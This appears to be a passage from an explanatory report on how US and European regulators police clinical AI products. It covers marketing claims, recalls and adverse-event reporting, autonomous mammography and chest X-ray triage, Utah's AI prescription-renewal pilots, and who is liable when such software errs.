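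In its warning letters, the FDA asked both companies to stop selling the products for the disputed uses and to reply within 15 business days. The letters did not impose fines, but the FDA mentioned seizure, court orders and civil penalties as possible next steps. It sent the letters about four months after the inspection of Exer Labs ended and about five months after SeniorLife's.

The intended use theory works well against a company that claims a function nobody has reviewed. Clark and colleagues found a related mismatch in about one device in eight, where the marketing mentioned AI but the clearance did not. The theory is much less useful against a company that exaggerates within its authorised use. If a firm has clearance for software that helps radiologists find breast cancer and overstates the gain in sensitivity, the intended use hasn't changed, so officials would have to show that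 the figure is misleading.

### HeHealth's 94.4%

In March 2024, HeHealth launched Calmara, an app that offered to check a sexual partner for infections by analysing a photograph. The company claimed an accuracy of up to 94.4% for more than ten conditions, including syphilis, herpes and HPV. No clinician reviewed the results before users saw them, so users depended on that figure being correct.

The FTC requires companies to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health, and to have it when they make the claim. In its letter to the company, the FTC (2024) listed several problems with HeHealth's main study:

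- Some of the images used to train and test the software came from people who had never had a laboratory test, so nobody knew for certain whether they were infected.
- The test used relatively few images, which made the result imprecise.
- Four of the five authors were HeHealth employees or paid consultants.
- The study covered four infections, while the app claimed to detect at least ten.

Staff also worried that the software would miss infected people without symptoms, because it looked for visible marks. Suppose 100 partners are infected and 70 of them have no visible signs. Even if the app recognised 94.4% of the visible infections, it would find only 28 of the 100, and the user would receive a reassuring answer about most of the others.

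The FTC demanded information on June 10, 2024, and closed the case on July 11. By then HeHealth had promised to withdraw Calmara and a related app and to delete customers' personal data. It had also promised refunds to US customers who had paid for a service they didn't receive and had answered its refund notice. The company and its founders also promised not to misrepresent the accuracy of any similar product. The FTC gave the small number of US users and sales as one reason for closing the case. It made no finding on whether HeHealth had broken the law.

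The case ended quickly and got the app off the market, but it set no precedent on how much evidence is enough. The FTC's standard also doesn't require a company to publish its evidence, so a maker of diagnostic software can have a good study to show the FTC if asked and still leave hospitals unable to check the claim.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It mainly targets companies that present an AI system as accurate while steering its answers towards an undisclosed goal, although its title seems to fit the cases above. In the FTC's announcement (2026), the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke of systems subverted "for ideological ends".

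According to Hall Render, a law firm that specialises in health care, the FTC's proposal separates deliberate steering from ordinary mistakes. It is not aimed at a chatbot that invents a drug interaction because of the technology's limits. A company that lies about how often this happens could still be liable, as it could before the proposal. The proposal would better fit a maker that advertised impartial treatment advice but had tuned its software to favour a sponsor's drug.

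The FTC also considers the overall impression a product gives, including its design and advertising, so a disclaimer may not be enough. It cites reports that consumers accept AI output without checking it further more than 90% of the time. If officials applied the same reasoning to clinical software, a maker that promised effortless reading could find it hard to rely on a small-print instruction for doctors to check everything. This is an inference, since the proposal concerns consumers and AI in general.

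Deliberate steering would be difficult to prove. AI systems can answer the same question in different ways, and the FTC has no test that separates an honest error from an intended one, as PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out. The comment period on the FTC's proposed statement closed on July 31, and PYMNTS later reported that the agency had not finalised it or said when it would. Even a final version would create no new legal duties, because it would only explain how the FTC reads existing law.

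According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the FTC has since 2025 cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about it. A false accuracy figure for a diagnostic product would be one such statement.

### Why claims about time are harder to police

None of these four cases centered on a claim about time or staffing. Pieces had promised savings of 30 minutes to 2 hours per user per shift in the same 2023 press release that gave its hallucination rate, but Texas challenged the accuracy figures.

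The accuracy and efficiency claims support each other. Singer and colleagues recount that Pieces told buyers its software wrote notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". If a summary saves five minutes of writing but takes three minutes to check against the record, it saves only two minutes overall. A hospital that believed the severe error rate was below 1 in 100,000 would see little reason to spend those three minutes checking.

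Testing the time saving would take far less data than testing the error rate. If the time a nurse spends on paperwork per shift has a standard deviation of one hour, about 63 shifts with the software and 63 without it would be enough to detect a 30-minute saving four times out of five, provided the shifts are independent.

It is hard to decide what to measure when testing a claim that a tool saves time. A hospital with slow computers and long forms has more time to save than other hospitals, so the maker can point to a customer for whom the claim is true. Staff may also save time by checking less, which looks like efficiency if only time is measured. And when a hospital saves less than it hoped, the maker can blame poor training or a badly fitted workflow, often with some justification.

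Neither legal theory suits claims about saving time very well. Promising to save time doesn't usually give a product a new medical purpose. The FDA quoted Exer Labs' offer to "automate treatment pathways", but as evidence that the company was promoting diagnosis and treatment. The deception theory covers objective claims about time, but the buyer is usually a hospital with lawyers and a purchasing department, and its loss is mostly money. An official with a small staff therefore has good reason to prioritize claims that endanger patients.

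Competitors may have more of an incentive to object. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, ruled on a rival's complaint about Starkey's AI hearing aids. Legal 500's *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026) reports that Starkey had promised "better hearing all around" based on a study in which more than 40% of users had no preference, above the 20% limit for an unqualified claim of that kind. Starkey agreed to change or drop the claims, though the division can only make recommendations. A rival could bring a similar complaint about a promise of faster reading, and might have the expertise to show what was wrong with the comparison behind it.

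### How a failure reaches the regulator

A product can harm patients even when its advertising was honest. In the United States, a maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act urgently to prevent serious harm to the public.

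Hospitals have narrower duties. They must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. An individual doctor may report a problem but usually has no legal duty to.

The reporting system relies on makers to collect complaints and recognise the serious ones. FDA inspectors found that neither Exer Labs nor SeniorLife had a procedure for handling complaints, and SeniorLife's managers acknowledged that they also had no written procedure for reporting adverse events. SeniorLife had recorded a complaint about changes to its test instructions to allow for age and disease, but left it open without clearly assessing whether it had to tell the FDA. When a maker has no such procedures, an absence of reports is poor evidence that its product is safe.

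### Recalls

A recall, as the FDA uses the term, is a manufacturer's correction or withdrawal of a device that breaks the law or endangers health. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one. The agency sorts recalls into three classes, from Class I, where the device could cause serious injury or death, to Class III, where harm is unlikely. For software, a recall often means an update, and the hospital may keep using the product throughout.

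Recalls are an incomplete record of faulty AI. A maker that retrains its software to find more small tumours may regard the change as an improvement to a product that already met its specifications. The new version might correct thousands of errors a year without any recall appearing in the FDA's database.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices and linked 60 to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation on record.

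The early timing suggests that more testing before sale could have found some of these faults. It is weaker evidence that untested devices fail more often, because a large share of AI devices, including many never recalled, reach the market without a clinical study. The FDA's list of AI devices also includes whole scanners, which a maker may recall over a fault unrelated to AI.

### Errors that a clinician accepted

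Suppose mammography software fails to mark a tumour, the radiologist misses it too, and the woman learns a year later that she has cancer. As written, the FDA's reporting rules cover this case. Under them, a device can contribute to an injury through poor design, inadequate instructions or even user error, so the radiologist's mistake doesn't excuse the manufacturer from reporting.

In practice the case may never reach the maker. The radiologist signed the report, and the label required the radiologist to read every image, so the hospital will probably treat the miss as a reading error. The software may also have worked as specified. If its stated sensitivity is 90%, it is expected to miss one cancer in ten, so a single miss doesn't show that it is broken. Someone would have to look up what the software displayed a year earlier to suspect it, and the hospital may not have kept that record.

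Errors that the clinician catches also usually go unreported. A radiologist who finds a tumour the tool had not marked writes it in the report and goes on to the next patient. Nobody has been harmed, so few people would stop to file a complaint about the tool's error.

Suppose a program misses 100 cancers a year across all its customers. Radiologists find 60 of them unaided, and the other 40 are discovered later. If hospitals review the earlier mammogram in half of those 40 cases, check the software's output in half of the cases they review, and report half of the misses they find to the maker, the maker learns of five. If an update doubled the misses to 200, the maker would learn of ten, an increase small enough to attribute to chance.

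EU device law goes a little further by requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious. This rule could reveal a gradual decline in accuracy, but only if someone counts the cases the software misses. Hospitals are best placed to do this by keeping the software's original output and comparing it with later diagnoses, whether or not the radiologist agreed with it at the time.

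## When can human review safely be removed?

Software's mistakes are even harder to find without a reviewer, because no clinician sees the case. But a reviewer is worth having only if they do more good than harm. By the error-rate formula, review makes the final result worse if the clinician overturns the AI when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong. Review also takes time that other patients need.

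Suppose an AI judges 5,000 mammograms normal, and one of them shows a cancer. If two radiologists each read all 5,000 at 39 seconds per mammogram, the average in the PRAIM study for examinations tagged normal, they would spend about 108 hours in total and might still miss the cancer. If they also recalled 0.5% of the healthy women, about 25 women would have needless tests.

One argument for keeping human review is that averages hide rare but serious failures. A reviewer who corrects one result in 1,000 looks almost useless, but that correction may save a life, while a wrong override may only lead to an extra scan for a healthy patient. Software can also repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it, whereas independent radiologists are less likely to all make the same mistake.

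Equipment and patients also change. A new scanner can shift the software's scores, and a programme that starts inviting younger women will send it images unlike the ones its maker tested it on.

Performance can differ between groups too. Suppose software detects 98% of cancers in nine-tenths of women and 80% in the rest. Its overall sensitivity of 96.2% would meet a 95% requirement, even though it misses cancers ten times as often in the smaller group.

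These problems are also harder to notice without a reviewer. When radiologists read every case, a rise in disagreements with the software can prompt an investigation. Without routine review, they could still read a random sample of the cleared cases, but with one cancer in 5,000, they would have to read thousands to find one that the software missed.

These are good reasons for someone to monitor the software, but weaker reasons for a radiologist to read every case, because one who approves everything in a few seconds won't notice the problems either.

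### Counting the cancers that nobody reads

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The AI clears half the examinations, including 2% of the cancers.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the AI, unread | 1.2 | 4,998.8 | 5,000 |
| Read by radiologists | 58.8 | 4,941.2 | 5,000 |

About one woman in 10,000 therefore has a cancer that nobody looks for. In a country that screens 3 million women a year, that is 360 women.

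But removing the readers harms only the women whose cancers the readers would have found, and radiologists miss cancers too. If they would have found half of the 1.2 cancers, the programme would miss an extra 0.6 per 10,000 women, or 180 a year in the larger country, and if they would have found none, it would miss no extra cancers. The readers' usual sensitivity is a poor guide to how many they would have found, because tumours that software scores as clearly normal may also be hard for people to see.

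Radiologists might make up for the loss by using some of the saved time to look harder at the cases they still read. They would need to find another 0.6 of the 58.8 cancers in those cases, which means raising their sensitivity by about one percentage point.

To find out how many cancers people would have caught in the examinations an AI cleared, researchers need human readings of those same examinations. PRAIM's radiologists found 20 cancers among examinations the AI had tagged normal, or about 0.8 per 10,000 women screened. However, they could see the tag and might have found more without it.

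The Spanish AITIC trial of Transpara assessed examinations from 31,301 women under both standard double reading and an AI strategy, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. The AI strategy left low-risk examinations unread, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this strategy found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

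This is the best evidence so far that a programme can leave most mammograms unread and still find more cancers. However, the AI strategy also gave radiologists AI support for the examinations they did read, and the extra cancers came from those examinations. If radiologists read every examination with the same support, they might find even more.

Whether human review can safely be removed also depends on the system's threshold. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes a system with a threshold set to reach 99% sensitivity and an alternative set to reach 97%. Among 60 cancers, the first would leave 0.6 unread and the second 1.8. The second would also clear more examinations, so a programme has to decide how many extra examinations it will read to avoid one more unread cancer.

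### An eye test in the family doctor's office

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, the test for diabetic retinopathy now sold as LumineticsCore, in April 2018. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

The company's pivotal trial recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after brief training, and an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 participants with analysable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The trial's preset minimums were 85% and 82.5%.

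The software missed 25 patients. A good eye specialist might have missed fewer, but many people with diabetes never see one. In ACCESS, a randomised trial published in 2024, all the young people offered the autonomous test completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way.

Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy and are as likely as other patients to keep an appointment. If they all took the autonomous test, it would find about 87 of them at the pivotal trial's sensitivity. A specialist who never made a mistake would find 22 if only 22% came, and would find more than the test only if attendance rose above 87%.

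The FDA authorised the test for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. People with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters need to see a specialist instead. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient is referred to a specialist. Otherwise, the patient is advised to return in 12 months. Patients also need to see a specialist if their photographs are too poor to analyse and retaking them doesn't help.

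These limits keep some of the harder cases away from the software. Because retinopathy usually develops slowly, the yearly test also gives the software another chance to find a case it missed, often before the patient loses any sight. A blocked brain artery causes harm too quickly for a later test to make up for a miss.

### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it is highly confident that the image shows no abnormality. Ruling out any abnormality is a much broader judgement than IDx-DR's, because a chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions.

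In a study published in 2023, a Danish team led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. Specialist radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink would have cleared 120 of the normal ones and 10 of the abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding. It would have sent the other 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays to a radiologist.

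The original hospital reports had identified only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays. That comparison favors the software, because a radiologist writing a routine report may leave out a minor or long-standing abnormality. ChestLink would have removed only 130 of the 1,529 readings, or 8.5%. It would probably clear a larger share of the X-rays that family doctors request, since more of those are normal.

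Oxipit introduces ChestLink to a hospital in stages. The company first runs the software on past X-rays to estimate how many it could clear. Radiologists then check the software's reports before it works alone. Oxipit reported no clinically relevant errors in its pilots, but those were supervised. Neither the pilots nor the Danish study shows how often errors would be discovered after radiologists stopped reviewing the X-rays.

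### What Vara's software may decide

Vara's September 2026 certificate allows its software, a Class IIb device, to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The certificate covers only organised population screening, as The Next Web notes, so the software may not clear a woman who comes to a clinic with a lump.

The company attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system, ATMON. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, explains in a Vara post that even a good model can drift when it meets new hardware, different workflows or a new age group. ATMON therefore tracks these items at each site:

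- the operating point, meaning the threshold at which the software calls an examination normal
- changes in the mammography equipment
- the health of the computer system and daily performance signals
- the rates of cancer detection and recall

ATMON can automatically stop autonomous triage and return the site to full reading if the signals go outside set limits, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). Neither Muff's post nor the company's press release gives the limits.

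Some faults would show up much sooner than others. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year, and a new machine makes the software clear 55% of examinations instead of 50%. The software would clear about 83 more examinations than usual in one month, four times the typical random variation, so ATMON could detect the change quickly.

Suppose the software starts to miss one type of tumour, and the share of cancers it wrongly clears rises from 2% to 10%. A site that normally finds 120 cancers a year would find about 10 fewer. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 11, so the detection rate might not reveal the fault even after a year. Combining data from many sites would help, as would linking the cleared examinations to later cancer diagnoses.

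Returning to full human reading after autonomous triage comes too late for a woman whose cancer the software missed last week, unless someone also rereads the recent cases. Muff compares such triage to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilot, but a pilot can take over while the flight is still under way.

The Next Web also points out that PRAIM, the study Vara cites as important evidence for the certification, tested only AI-supported double reading. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. A notified body assessed the product, but Vara hasn't said which one. Rollout depends on each country's guidelines, according to Vara's press release on Business Wire, and Muff does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage immediately.

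### Who wants to keep the reviewer?

In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI. Ridley summarises their letter in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They argued that equipment and imaging methods vary widely between hospitals, and that nobody could reliably ensure an algorithm kept working over time. Radiologists also consider the patient's wider situation and notice diseases they weren't asked to look for. The societies wanted supervised AI to build a record of safety in wide use first.

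They did support one kind of autonomous software, which would look for conditions such as emphysema or osteoporosis in scans done for other reasons and then notify the patient's care team. Radiologists often see these conditions, but the findings can go unnoticed in their reports. The software adds a check without replacing the radiologist's reading, so a patient whose condition it misses is no worse off than without it.

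The societies later became more open to the idea. In January 2024 they joined radiology societies from Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand in a statement that suggested ways to assess whether AI tools were suitable for "possible autonomous function". The ACR still wants regulators to check products before sale, as its warnings about Harrison.ai's petition showed.

ATMON is meant to provide the long-term check that the societies found missing in 2020. Their concern about unexpected diseases also applies less to screening mammograms, which look for one disease, than to chest X-rays.

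Supporters of separate roles think having a clinician and an AI work on the same case can waste the strengths of both. Agarwal and colleagues reached this conclusion after radiologists misused an AI's predictions. Vara describes a similar approach, decision referral, in which the software decides the cases it is very confident about and leaves the harder ones to a radiologist. In 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed dividing the work by task as well, for example having the AI prepare background information before a doctor interprets the scan.

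Dividing cases works only if the software can identify the hard ones. If it produces a wrong result with high confidence, nobody reviews the mistake before it affects the patient. When Vara's researchers presented decision referral, they said it would reduce work "without discarding the final oversight of the radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. The new certificate removes that oversight for the cleared cases.

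MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) reports that people in UK public discussions were more comfortable with AI that supports clinicians than with AI that makes high-stakes decisions on its own. They also wanted transparency and evidence that the technology works for everyone. But their answers might depend on the alternative, because someone who can see a doctor tomorrow has less reason to accept an autonomous test than someone who would otherwise go untested.

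### Utah's prescription renewals

A regulator can also withdraw human review in stages, an approach the UK is exploring and Utah is already trying with prescription renewals. In January 2026, Utah waived some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions. Federal law doesn't allow AI to do this, but the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

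The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the renewal procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses, and either renews the medicine for up to 90 days or refers the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

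Utah has since approved a pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI chooses and prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the pilot's stages, which resemble Doctronic's.

| Pilot | Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
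| Nolla (acne) | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month |

Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians will review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would take much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires checks on all of them.

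Under the agreement, each stage ends after a set number of patients. The safety protocol lists measures such as agreement with physicians but sets no pass mark for them. Even if reviewers found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This was a good answer about the first stage, but the later stages remove that approval, so it did not show that they would be safe.

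Results from the first five months looked encouraging. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. After a second physician reviewed those cases, at least one of the two had considered 97% of the renewal recommendations appropriate.

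The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. A stricter test would also send some approved renewals to a second physician and count any new objections. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

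Physicians can also agree with the software because both lack the same information. According to a JAMA Internal Medicine article summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), public documents do not show that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. Under the protocol, the software asks whether the patient has had the right tests, but a patient may not remember or may not know that the result was abnormal.

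The pilot was still in its first stage in August. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. Among the renewals under review, 13 raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. That is roughly 2% if the physicians reviewed about 600 renewals, and a higher rate if they reviewed fewer. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

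There is also little evidence yet that patients benefit. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that there was no robust evidence of benefits. The office planned to measure most benefits in the later stages.

The state has continued the programme but, according to HealthDay, dropped two drugs from the list. Its later agreements are stricter in some ways. Two other companies approved in October, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written permission before they reduce human oversight, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. August AI will also renew prescriptions, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that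 its software must screen patients for suicidal thoughts. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that outside evaluators will assess August AI's pilot.

### Who is liable?

When a clinician signs a wrong report, the patient can usually claim against the clinician or the hospital, but must show that the care fell below a reasonable standard. Following the AI's advice isn't automatically a defence, and ignoring it can count against the clinician. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. Radiologists who know this may follow the software even when they doubt it.

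When nobody signs a prescription renewal, the patient may not know whom to blame. The JAMA Internal Medicine article lists five parties to an automated renewal: the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. According to Nonalgorithmic, the article reports that Doctronic's terms deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration.

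Fortune reports that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies but releases the AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to each patient. The protocol provides for logging every decision, so the evidence may exist, but a patient could find it hard to get. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* lists clearer liability terms and better record-keeping among later improvements to the pilot.

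In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The maker can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability, and it remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

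These rules would help a patient whose mammogram the software wrongly cleared because of a faulty update, but they would help less if the software had worked as specified. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a maker that discloses that its software misses 2% of cancers could argue that a single miss is not a defect. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have no negligent radiologist or defective product on which to base a claim.

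Even careful radiologists miss some tumours, so a woman screened today can be in the same position. But a programme that adopts rule-out software chooses in advance to leave some scans that contain cancer unread by a radiologist. It could set aside part of the money it saves to compensate the women whose cancers are missed this way, without requiring them to prove fault.
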